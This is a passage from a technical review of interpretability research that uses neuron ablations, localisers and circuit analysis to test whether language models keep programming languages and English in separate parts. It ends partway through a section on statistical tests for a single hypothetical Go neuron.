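Kumar and colleagues show how much results can depend on the number of components kept for a search. They ranked attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks by their effect on the model's preference for Rust, C# or PHP over Python. They then searched the highest-ranked ones for a small group that could transfer the preference to a Python prompt. They compared each group with 30 random groups of the same size and corrected for the number of tests. One of 15 combinations of model and language passed this comparison when they kept 12 components, and that one and five others passed when they kept 40.

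Their choice of text mattered even more. The difference between prompts in the two languages was about 1.6, out of a maximum of 2, on short prompts that ended just where the model had to begin a function. It was only about 0.01 on ordinary code, because the next word rarely distinguished the languages. These experiments concern much larger components than neurons, and they test whether a group of components can produce a preference, not whether the model needs that group. But neuron ablations involve similar choices, and plotting the harm to each language against the number of neurons ablated would show which conclusions depend on those choices.

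### Eleven languages measured by perplexity

Kargaran and colleagues tested more languages than Yin's group and measured damage differently. In Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-7B, they used LAPE to choose about 400 neurons for each of 11 programming languages and for English. They then removed each set and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, for every language. The results for Llama-3.1-8B include the same three pairs. Larger numbers mean more damage.

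| Language tested | Paired with | Rise without its own neurons | Rise without the other language's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Python | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Python | Go | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C++ | Java | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Java | C++ | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Python | JavaScript | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| JavaScript | Python | 0.46 | 0.09 |

All three pairs pass the double dissociation test, including the pair of Python and JavaScript. So does every pair among the 11 programming languages, because each language's perplexity rose most when its own neurons were removed. Some of the gaps are tiny, however, and there are no error estimates. Java's perplexity, for example, rose by 0.07 without the Java neurons and by 0.05 without the C# neurons.

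Kargaran and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they could not identify neurons specific to Java or C#. They applied a different test, whether removing a language's neurons harms that language more than the others. The Java neurons fail this test because removing them raised perplexity by 0.08 for C++ and 0.09 for JavaScript, slightly more than for Java. The C++ neurons also fail because removing them raised perplexity more for C (0.32) than for C++ (0.23).

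The Java neurons matter more to Java than any other set does, but they matter just as much to some other languages, and a crossover does not rule that out. As Kargaran and colleagues removed more neurons, the gap between the chosen language and the others usually grew, but it stayed small for C#, Java, C++ and HTML.

They suggest that Java and C# share more of their neurons with other languages. To support this, they measured how closely the model's internal representations of the same program matched across languages, and C# and Java were among the closest matches. LAPE may also be part of the explanation, because if the neurons that matter most for Java are also active in C#, C++ and C, it will reject them and select less important ones.

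Yin's group used PLS to find a set of Java neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. With these neurons removed, the model solved 36 fewer Java problems but only seven fewer C++ problems. Some of the neurons may well be equally important for C#, which was not among the study's five languages, so this result does not necessarily contradict the difficulty with Java.

### Why the two measures disagree

Both experiments tried LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B. In one, removing about 400 Go neurons raised Go's perplexity more than any other ablation did for any language. In the other, Yin and colleagues removed 1,260 Go neurons chosen by LAPE, and the number of Go problems the model solved fell by less than two. The two groups removed different sets of neurons, and Yin and colleagues also included units in the attention layers. But even the same ablation can affect perplexity and problem-solving differently.

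Perplexity is an average over every token in a file. In ordinary code from GitHub, these tokens include comments, licence notices and the names of imported packages. A model may need to predict them well to get a low perplexity, but not to solve a short programming problem. An ablation that makes the model worse at predicting only these tokens would raise perplexity without making the model worse at programming.

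Slight damage to a model can also make most of its programs fail. Suppose an ablation gives each token a 3% chance of being a fatal mistake, and a program is 60 tokens long. The chance of no fatal mistake is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%, so most programs would fail even though the average prediction might be only slightly worse. The fall from 57 solved Go problems to seven therefore doesn't show that the 315 neurons contain most of what the model knows about Go.

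Rises in perplexity are also hard to compare between languages. Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss per token, so an increase of 1.00 reflects a larger rise in loss when the starting value is low. Going from 3 to 4 adds 0.29 to the loss, while going from 10 to 11 adds only 0.10. The rises of 1.00 for Go and 0.40 for Python could reflect different starting points as well as different amounts of damage. As with problems solved, this does not affect the crossover.

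Experiments on natural languages suggest that the choice of neurons also explains some of the disagreement. *CRANE* (2026) compares LAPE with a method that chooses neurons by their relevance to the model's output. On tests of language understanding in Llama-2-7B, removing LAPE neurons caused small and fairly uniform losses across languages. Removing the same number of neurons chosen by relevance to Vietnamese lowered accuracy on Vietnamese questions from 37% to 22%. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so 22% is no better than guessing, and further damage would not have shown up in the score.

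### CodeLlama and the last layers

Kargaran and colleagues found much weaker effects in CodeLlama-7B, which Meta trained mainly on code. Removing a programming language's neurons never raised that language's perplexity by more than 0.15, and for Java and C# the rise was 0.00. They suggest that a model trained so heavily on code shares its neurons among programming languages.

The small changes alone do not support the explanation that languages share these neurons. If the neurons were shared and important, removing them should have harmed several languages, but it harmed almost none. The model may have had other neurons that could compensate, or LAPE may have selected neurons that did not matter. Larger ablations are better evidence of sharing. When the experimenters removed more than 12,500 neurons selected for one language, this sometimes harmed other languages more than that one.

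In both models, which have 32 layers numbered from 0 to 31, Kargaran and colleagues found most of the chosen neurons in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller concentration in layers 18 to 22. Many of these neurons counted as specific to more than one language. The neurons that LAPE assigned to a single programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, and Llama-3.1-8B had more of them than CodeLlama did.

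The last layers turn the model's internal state into a prediction of the next token. Neurons there may help the model write "func" instead of "def" without contributing to how it represents the concept of a function. Removing them could leave the model able to read Go but not write it. HumanEval-X would not reveal the difference, because it tests only writing. Researchers could test reading by having the ablated model translate Go programs into Python or predict their output.

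Later work indicates that these locations may not apply to other models. For natural languages, *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) finds that language-selective neurons in models trained to follow instructions are mainly in the final layers, rather than at both ends of the network. Both groups working on programming languages used models without that training. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) found that activity specific to certain Python and Rust constructs peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but around layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

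### Replications and newer models

The models in these experiments are small or old by current standards. CodeLlama dates from 2023 and the other two from 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B solves fewer than half of the benchmark's problems even before ablation. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to models with more than 70 billion parameters, or to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward units for each token. The differences between their own two models are a good reason for caution.

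Nobody appears to have repeated either set of ablations on a current model, but later papers already cite the findings. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), for example, lists the existence of language-specific neurons as a key result from Yin's group.

Wilam ran the closest later test of neurons in code models, counting each output value of a feed-forward block as a neuron. Wilam looked for neurons that were active whenever a word such as "import" or "while" had its normal role in a program, but not when it appeared in a comment, a string or a variable name. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B each often used some of the same neurons for equivalent constructs in Python and Rust. The overlap for loops was 34% of the smaller of the two languages' neuron sets in Qwen and 53% in DeepSeek, but the overlap for function definitions was only 4% and 15%.

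Wilam then zeroed the neurons for seven Python constructs in the Qwen model and checked whether this harmed the normal use of each word more than its other uses. Four constructs passed clearly against random neurons, and two passed narrowly. The seventh, "break", failed because zeroing random neurons produced a larger difference than zeroing the chosen ones, so without the control it would have looked like a success.

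Wilam describes this as a test for double dissociation, but each result concerns one set of neurons and two uses of a word, which in neuropsychology is a single dissociation. The experiment also did not measure whether removing the Python neurons harmed the model's performance on Rust, which would be useful to know given how much the sets of neurons for loops overlap.

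## Separating natural language from code inside a model

Researchers can test a code model for a double dissociation between English and code, a test for which they have not found suitable human patients. They can remove the neurons that serve English and see whether the model still handles code, then remove the neurons that serve code and see whether it still handles English. Few researchers have tried this, and each attempt so far covers only part of the comparison.

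### English neurons in two Llama models

Kargaran and colleagues ablated neurons associated with 11 programming languages and with English, which they represented with Wikipedia articles. Removing the English neurons made Llama-3.1-8B and CodeLlama-7B worse at predicting Wikipedia text but had very little effect on their predictions of code. In CodeLlama, English was the only language whose neurons, when removed, clearly hurt predictions of that language more than predictions of the others.

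The reverse result is less informative. In these small ablations, removing one programming language's neurons had a negligible effect on the other languages, including English. But a model without its Go neurons still has its Python neurons, so this does not show how losing code in general would affect English.

LAPE will also probably miss neurons that are specific to code in general. With 12 languages, the highest possible score is ln 12, or 2.48. A neuron equally active in all 11 programming languages and never in English scores ln 11, or 2.40, so it looks almost completely unspecific. A neuron active only in English scores 0, so LAPE can find it. Pooling the 11 programming languages into one category would fix this, because the code neuron would then score 0 as well.

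The English neurons may also serve only some kinds of English text. Code files on GitHub contain many comments in English, and a model that could no longer process English should predict those comments badly. The small effect on code could mean that comments make up too little of the files to matter, or that the neurons mainly serve encyclopedic prose. Measuring the loss on comments separately would help distinguish these explanations.

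### English words in the middle of a translation

Kargaran and colleagues also found signs of English inside the models while the models were processing code. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the running vector from a middle layer. This shows which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer.

They had the models translate programs between seven programming languages. At each layer, they took the ten most probable tokens and checked whether each appeared in an English dictionary or among the keywords of 22 programming languages. In the first half of the 32 layers, neither English words nor programming keywords had noticeable probability. From about layer 15, the probability of both rose sharply. Both were at first more probable than the correct next token, but it overtook them in later layers.

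In one example, CodeLlama was translating a loop from Java to Rust. Its middle layers favoured words such as "interval", "range", "until" and "ten", none of which is a keyword in either language. Rust code uses two dots for a range of numbers, and "until" expresses much the same idea.

The overall counts are less convincing than this example. An English dictionary contains far more words than any list of keywords, so more tokens will match it by chance. It also contains "if", "for" and "while", which a model needs for code whether or not it uses English.

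The finding that models pass through English while processing code is compatible with the finding that removing English neurons does little damage to code, because the two concern different neurons. LAPE selects neurons that are active on English and rarely on code. The neurons that make "until" probable during a translation into Rust must be active on code, so LAPE probably excludes them.

A vector that resembles the word "until" does not necessarily involve English grammar. The model may represent stopping at a limit the same way in every notation, and "until" may simply be the token closest to that representation.

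### A language localiser for models

LAPE compares languages with one another. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, instead compared sentences with strings of nonwords, as neuroscientists do to find the brain's language network. They gave models 240 of each, all 12 items long, and looked for units that responded more to the sentences. Each unit was an entry in the running vector after a layer, rather than a feed-forward neuron. Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096, or 131,072, such units.

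They then zeroed the most selective units in 10 models and tested the models on three collections of language tasks. Zeroing just 0.125% of the units, about 164 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, lowered scores substantially (Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.8), while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect (d = 0.1). With the most selective 1% zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With a random 1% zeroed, it still completed the familiar sentence.

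The language units responded less to C++ code and to equations than to sentences, much as the language network does in people. This shows response selectivity, but a dissociation requires evidence that some other ability survives when the units are damaged. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test whether the damaged models could still process code, and a model that produces "of An O of An O of" may well be unable to write a program either.

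Hanna and colleagues suspect that the localiser picked out units with unusually large activations, whose loss would disrupt the whole model. Testing the ablated model on code would help to settle this, because a general disruption should ruin code as well as English, whereas the loss of a language network should leave at least some coding ability.

Other localisers have been less successful in models. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a contrast meant to find a counterpart of the multiple-demand network, but it found units specialised for reasoning in only three of the 10 models. Jamaa and colleagues tested a localiser of this kind, which compared hard with easy arithmetic, and another for understanding beliefs. As controls, they removed random units or the least active ones. Removing the chosen units did not cause significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks.

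Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language localiser, so their results are not direct evidence against it. Their arithmetic contrast was also limited to addition and subtraction. But the multiple-demand network is the one that responds most strongly to code in people. Without a reliable way to find its counterpart in a model, researchers cannot use the two localisers to build a double dissociation between language and code.

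### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Ablation can show that some parts of a model are necessary for a task, but not that they are enough to do it. Hanna and colleagues therefore looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task even when the rest of the model receives misleading activations. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

Five of the tasks required grammar or word knowledge, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Five others required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation, such as giving a plausible end date for a war that began in 1842. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

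The overlap between two tasks' circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.15 for two grammar tasks, 0.11 for two reasoning tasks and 0.11 for a grammar task paired with a reasoning task. If the models had a single network for grammar, two grammar tasks should overlap much more than a grammar task and a reasoning task.

They also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Let m be the whole model's score on a task, m₀ its score when every part receives misleading activations, and m_C the score with only the circuit working properly. The circuit's faithfulness is

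F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1, and one that contributes nothing scores 0. The median score was 0.11 when a grammar circuit performed another grammar task and 0.14 when a reasoning circuit performed another reasoning task. When the circuit and the task came from different groups, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

This separation is more convincing than the overlap result, and it became clearer when Hanna and colleagues built the circuits from individual units. The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends mostly on the important ones. Even so, the typical grammar circuit recovered only 11% of the performance on another grammar task, which looks more like a collection of separate mechanisms than one language network.

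All the circuits included every feed-forward block in the model, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran between these blocks. Leaving out the common connections cut every circuit to half its size or less, but the median overlap only fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

None of the tasks involved code. The closest were symbolic arithmetic, such as "25 + 3 =", and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with the grammar circuits, close to that of reasoning tasks written in English. The English wording of the reasoning tasks therefore probably does not explain their overlap with the grammar circuits.

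### Language, reasoning and Python in larger models

Han and colleagues ran the closest existing test of English against code, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks fell into four groups: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Five of the 20 formal reasoning tasks asked for the output of a short Python function.

For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect. They then disrupted those neurons while the model did each of the other tasks. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

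| Tasks tested | Loss after disrupting neurons from the same group | Loss after disrupting neurons from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning, including Python | 32.0 | 1.9 |

This is a strong double dissociation between language and the other abilities, although the last column averages over three groups of neurons. Han and colleagues do not report Python separately, but their averages limit how far Python accuracy could have fallen. Disrupting the language neurons lowered accuracy on the 38 other tasks by 0.46 points on average, or about 17.5 points in total. If the five Python tasks accounted for all of this loss, they would have lost 3.5 points each on average. They could have lost more only if some of the other tasks improved.

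However, the way the neurons were disrupted may have preserved the model's performance on Python. The replacement values came from slightly altered problems, for example with a plus sign changed to a multiplication sign. A neuron that helps the model read Python in general would have nearly the same value for both problems, so the replacement would barely disrupt it.

Zeroing does not have this weakness, and it shows a smaller but still clear dissociation. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 on the others. By the same calculation, the Python tasks would have lost at most about 5 points each.

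A more serious limitation is that Han and colleagues chose neurons by estimating each one's effect at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. This could have missed neurons that matter only while the model reads the earlier lines of a program. The experiment therefore supports a separation between English and Python neurons more strongly for producing answers than for reading.

The language tasks shared about 10% of their neurons with one another and 1% with other tasks, a much sharper division than Hanna and colleagues found. The larger models may be more divided, but three of the eight language tasks tested almost the same thing, whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and tasks that similar would share neurons in any model.

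### Models with artificial aphasia

In 2026, three groups damaged language models to see whether the models would make the same errors as people with aphasia. They focused mainly on Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.

Wang and colleagues further trained two models on speech transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and identified the units that contributed most to learning each type of speech. Damaging these units lowered the models' scores on an adapted clinical test more systematically than random damage of the same size. The units identified for Wernicke's are less certain because they came from only 63 samples, compared with 313 for Broca's.

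Roll and colleagues zeroed weights in different parts of five small models and scored 112,426 responses for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom appeared, but the combinations mostly differed from those in 6,000 responses from people. Damage to attention layers caused at least one symptom about as often as damage to feed-forward layers (56.8% and 59.4% of responses), but the kinds of symptom differed.

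*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted search. The experimenters trained a classifier to recognise types of aphasia, then looked for attention heads whose removal would make a model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich resemble speech with a chosen type of aphasia. They succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models.

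These results do not show that the models have separate parts for the two types of aphasia. The heads for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped heavily, with a median of 54% of the smaller set also belonging to the larger one. The search had found damage that produced the intended type once, but when the damaged models responded to new prompts, only one of 184 answers showed it.

All three groups measured the damage with language tests, and none tested code. The search for attention heads came closest to testing other abilities, because it included exam questions on world history and global facts. The log probability of the correct answer fell by a median of 0.89, equivalent to a drop in probability by a factor of about 2.4. The models may have lost some of their knowledge or had trouble reading the questions. In either case, the result doesn't clearly show that an ability other than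 language was spared, which a dissociation would require.

### A shared core beside separate parts

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* distinguishes weights that matter for English, Chinese and French alike from weights that matter mainly for one of them. Zeroing the most important 1% of the shared weights raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

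The damaged model's perplexity is too high to be explained by lost information alone. The vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so a model with no information, giving every token the same probability, would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model's perplexity was about 25 times that, which means it often assigned high probability to the wrong tokens.

The experimenters also used the models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing shared weights reduced the accuracy of these predictions by about 60%. Removing the weights specific to one language mainly affected predictions for speakers of that language. The experiment covered only natural languages, but a model could also organise English and code with a large shared core and a few specific parts.

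A model that uses most of its neurons for both English and code could still show a perfect double dissociation. Suppose it has 1,000 neurons and uses 900 for both, 50 only for English and 50 only for code. Each ability needs the 900 shared neurons as well as its own 50.

| Neurons removed | English score | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| 50 for English | 10 | 90 |
| 50 for code | 90 | 10 |
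| 900 shared | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows show a clean double dissociation, although the two abilities share about 95% of their neurons. In the earlier four-unit network, the units that looked specialized served both tasks. Here the 100 specific neurons each serve only one ability, and the experimenter's only mistake would be to conclude that the model handles English and code separately.

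Researchers could easily make that mistake, because their selection methods exclude the core. LAPE excludes neurons that are active in every language, the 1.5-to-1 rule excludes neurons that matter about equally to two languages, and a localiser subtracts whatever its two conditions have in common.

Han and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they disrupted the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that were most important for a task, scores fell by 18.3 points on tasks from the same group and by 2.0 on tasks from other groups. When they disrupted the top 5%, scores fell by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The highest-ranked neurons were thus fairly specific to the task's group, and lower-ranked ones were less so, though some of this change may reflect heavier damage to the model.

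When removing a set of neurons ruins performance on everything, as with the "language-agnostic" neurons of Yin and colleagues, the removal may just have broken the model, so the result does not establish a core shared by English and code. Better evidence would come from replacing the activations of a few of these neurons at a time with their averages, instead of zeros, and checking whether performance on English and code declines together before the model collapses.

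### Where the comparison with the brain fails

People learn to speak in early childhood and learn to program, if at all, many years later. By then they already have a language network and a multiple-demand network, so programming has to use existing brain networks. A model learns English and code during the same training. Both are sequences of tokens, and learning to predict the next token adjusts the same weights for both.

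Natural language and code are also mixed in the training data. Programs contain English comments and names, and web pages about programming contain code. The evidence that people can reason without the brain's language network therefore gives little reason to expect a similar boundary in a model. Brain scans have found no area reserved for code, but a model could still have neurons reserved for it.

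Han and colleagues nevertheless see the similarity between models and brains as a sign of a general principle. They suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, which is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. Another explanation for specialised brain areas is that they save energy, but this would not explain specialisation in a model, which uses no less energy when fewer of its neurons are active.

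A localiser may also measure something different in a model than in a person. Sentences and nonwords look alike to a person, apart from their meaning and grammar. But a model usually receives a nonword as a sequence of word fragments that rarely occurred together in its training data. Units that respond more strongly to sentences may therefore be responding partly to how closely the text resembles that data.

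Testing which abilities survive damage is also harder in a model than in a patient. Researchers can give patients problems that involve no words, but a text-only model receives every task as tokens, and coding benchmarks usually describe each problem in English. If removing English neurons lowered a model's score on such a benchmark, the model might still be able to program but no longer be able to interpret the problem descriptions. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by having it complete programs without comments or write programs specified by example inputs and outputs.

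## Testing a claim about a single neuron

When Yin and colleagues removed their 315 Go neurons from Llama-3.1-8B, the model solved 50 fewer Go problems. If every neuron contributed equally to that drop, removing one would lower the score by about 0.16 problems. The standard error of the Go score is about six problems, so the benchmark could not detect a change that small. Testing a single neuron requires a more sensitive measure, and the result for the whole set is a poor guide to the result for one neuron.

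### From a set to its members

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that repeatedly matter for the same predictions. One group of six neurons makes the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six greatly changed the model's predictions, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

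To see what each neuron contributed, they switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, then removed the six neurons in every possible combination. They measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is 0 for no change and grows as the predictions move further from the originals.

| Neurons left working | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
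| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, but the other five work equally well without it. On these prompts, the model depends on the group but not on any particular neuron in it.

Another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, is organised differently. Removing one of its neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An experimenter who removed only whole groups could not tell these two cases apart.

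Damage can also appear suddenly. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, which uses a broader definition of "neuron", Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after they removed one critical neuron, 0.46 after two and 0.000005 after three. These neurons are critical for language in general, so an experimenter who tested only Go could mistake one of them for a Go-specific neuron.

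The 315 Go neurons could be organised in any of these ways. Shilov and colleagues could try all 64 combinations of six neurons, but 315 neurons have about 10⁹⁵ combinations, so researchers have to choose which neurons to test alone and which to test together.

### The Go "return" neuron

The best-known claim about a single neuron for a programming language predates the Go set. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to recognise properties of a text, such as its language, from the activation of one neuron. In Pythia-1B, they found a neuron that was active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

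Many languages use this keyword, so the neuron must also have been responding to something earlier in the file. That could be anything from the program's structure to its indentation.

Gurnee and colleagues then set neurons of this kind to zero and measured the model's loss on different kinds of text. The loss rose clearly in each neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere. This is evidence of selective necessity, but the effect depended heavily on model size. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model (about 12,000 neurons) and by 0.2% in the largest (about 524,000). Llama-3.1-8B has nearly as many neurons as the largest Pythia model, so removing a single Go neuron there may well have a similarly small effect.

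They also warned that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. One of their neurons distinguished the titles of scientific papers from random text very well, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which barely appeared in the test because they are rare in random text.

Nobody appears to have retested the Go neuron, but Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) later examined a similar neuron for German in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They studied Pythia-70M at many points during its training and found 229 neurons that at some point distinguished German from English well. Removing any one of them usually had no noticeable effect, but removing one particular neuron raised the finished model's loss on German by over 10%.

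Early in training, that neuron already distinguished German from the other languages well, but removing it raised the German loss by only 0.4%. The model learned to use the neuron's output gradually and came to depend on it for German only much later.

Quirke and colleagues also worked out what the neuron does. They removed it while keeping all later components at their original activations, which isolates its direct effect on the output. The neuron directly makes common German tokens more likely. It also acts indirectly, because some later neurons complete common German phrases only when it is active. These findings are much better evidence about function than a rise in loss alone, but they compared German only with English, so the neuron might also be useful for other languages, such as Dutch.

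Single neurons can have large effects in bigger models too, at least on narrow tasks. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether statements were true or false. Replacing one neuron's activation with its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 52.7%.

### When one neuron has several functions

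A feature is a property of a text, such as being Go code or containing a certain phrase. Superposition means a model represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must help represent several features.

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that responded to the phrase "social security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, so no single neuron's activation identified the phrase reliably, but the sum of the three activations did so almost perfectly.

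Superposition can produce a false positive. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two kinds of text hardly ever occur together, so sharing neurons causes little confusion. An experimenter who removed one of these neurons and tested only programming languages would find that the removal harmed only performance on Python, and the neuron would wrongly appear to be dedicated to Python.

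Ablating a single neuron can also produce a false negative. If three neurons together represent a feature of Go, removing one may leave enough of the pattern for the model to use. Removing it may instead harm Java and English as well as Go, if the neuron also helps represent features of those languages. In either case, the experimenter would correctly reject the claim that the neuron is Go-specific but might wrongly conclude that the model has no Go-specific feature.

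It is still unclear how serious this problem is. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. They argue that such neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as the features extracted with sparse autoencoders, which are used to separate overlapping features. Shilov and colleagues, however, tested new prompts and, for only 10.3% of them, found a group of up to 128 neurons that accounted for what at least one layer contributed. They found no such group for the rest, though their method may have missed some. Both results support studying small groups of neurons more than studying single neurons.

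### When other components compensate

The clearest example of compensation comes from attention heads, which are much larger than neurons. GPT-2 small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads normally supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

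Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for removed attention heads on ordinary text in several models, including Pythia-1B, which contains the "return" neuron. They compared what a head directly adds to the score of the correct next token with how far that score falls when they remove the head. If the head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, other components have made up 0.3. The compensation was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the correct token's score rose when the head was removed.

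Part of this compensation is automatic. Before its final step, the model rescales its running vector to a standard size. If removing a head makes the vector smaller, rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling explains perhaps 30% of the compensation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation in their true-or-false task to rescaling.

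The two papers also disagree about the rest of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda doubted that it has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of it occurs because some components always oppose the main neuron's signal, and oppose it less when it weakens, rather than because the model reacts to damage. When they changed the signal in steps, the contributions of 68 of the 81 components they examined changed roughly in proportion. This is good evidence against backups that switch on only after a certain amount of damage, but it comes mainly from one task with one-word answers.

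Removing a neuron that is important for Go may have no effect, which gives a false negative. Ablation can also give a false positive. If a neuron contributes to both Go and Python but the model can compensate well for its loss only in Python, removing it will harm only Go, and the neuron will wrongly appear to be Go-specific.

### Programs for testing one Go neuron

Suppose researchers want to test one of the 315 neurons, chosen before they collect any new data. They take 200 programming tasks, describe each in English, and write a solution in Go, Python, C and Rust. They run the same tests on all four programs to confirm that they do the same thing. The original solution should be in Go for half of the tasks and in another language for the rest, since translated code often retains patterns from the original. None of the programs should have been used to choose the neuron.

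Even matched Go and Python programs look different. Go's standard formatting tool indents lines with tabs, while Python programmers normally use spaces, so a neuron that responds to tabs would look like a Go neuron in almost any collection of ordinary files. The researchers therefore also need Go programs indented with spaces and Python programs indented with tabs. They can also replace Go's ":=" with a longer "var" declaration, use ":=" heavily in Python, and put words such as "func" into Python comments and variable names.

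Another control is to shuffle the tokens of each Go program. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) used shuffled text to study neurons for natural languages. Removing the neurons that stood out in both normal and shuffled text did the most damage. Removing those that stood out only in normal text did less, and for English and French it improved predictions. Many apparently language-specific neurons may therefore respond to which words or characters appear, regardless of their order.

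The invented results below show why these controls matter. They give the average rise in loss per token, in thousandths, after removing each of three hypothetical neurons.

| Text | Neuron for Go | Neuron for tabs | Neuron for error checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Python | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go indented with spaces | 3.9 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Python indented with tabs | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
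| Rust | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| English | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A neuron specific to Go, a neuron for tabs and a neuron for error checks all give the same results on ordinary Go and Python. Changing the indentation distinguishes the neuron for tabs. Testing on Rust and C distinguishes the neuron for error checks, because programs in those languages also often return errors as values. It matters to include closely related languages, as Kargaran and colleagues found with Java and C#. Comparing Go only with Python and JavaScript makes it easier for a neuron to appear specific to Go.

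### Measuring the effect

For each task, the researchers measure the loss on the Go and Python programs before and after removing the neuron. They then calculate the interaction:

D = (rise in Go loss) − (rise in Python loss)

In the invented example, D averages 3.5 thousandths for the Go neuron. If D has a standard deviation of 14 thousandths across the 200 tasks, the standard error of the average is 14 / √200, or about 0.99 thousandths. The average is then about 3.5 standard errors above zero (p = 0.0005).

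The researchers need to compare each program's loss in the intact model with its loss in the ablated model, because some programs are much harder to predict than others. The loss might easily have a standard deviation of 300 thousandths across programs. If the researchers used one group of 200 Go programs for the intact model and a different 200 for the ablated model, the standard error of the rise in Go loss would be 300 × √(2 / 200), or 30 thousandths. That is more than eight times the effect they are looking for.

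The p-value shows that the result would probably hold for other programs of the same kind, but not that the neuron is unusual. Go might be easier to disrupt than Python, in which case removing almost any neuron would give a positive D. The researchers should therefore calculate D for, say, 999 other neurons from the same layer with similar activations, output weights and effects on the average loss. If two of these have a D at least as large as the candidate's, the candidate's rank gives p = (2 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.003.

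Even a very high rank supports only selective necessity, since some neuron in every layer must have the largest D.

A double dissociation would require the corresponding comparisons with a Python neuron as well.

### Testing one neuron or screening them all

The threshold of 0.05 is suitable for a neuron that researchers chose beforehand. If they instead test all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about 22,900 will pass by chance even if none is specific to Go. To keep the chance of any false positive at 5%, they need to divide the threshold by the number of tests:

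0.05 / 458,752 ≈ 0.00000011

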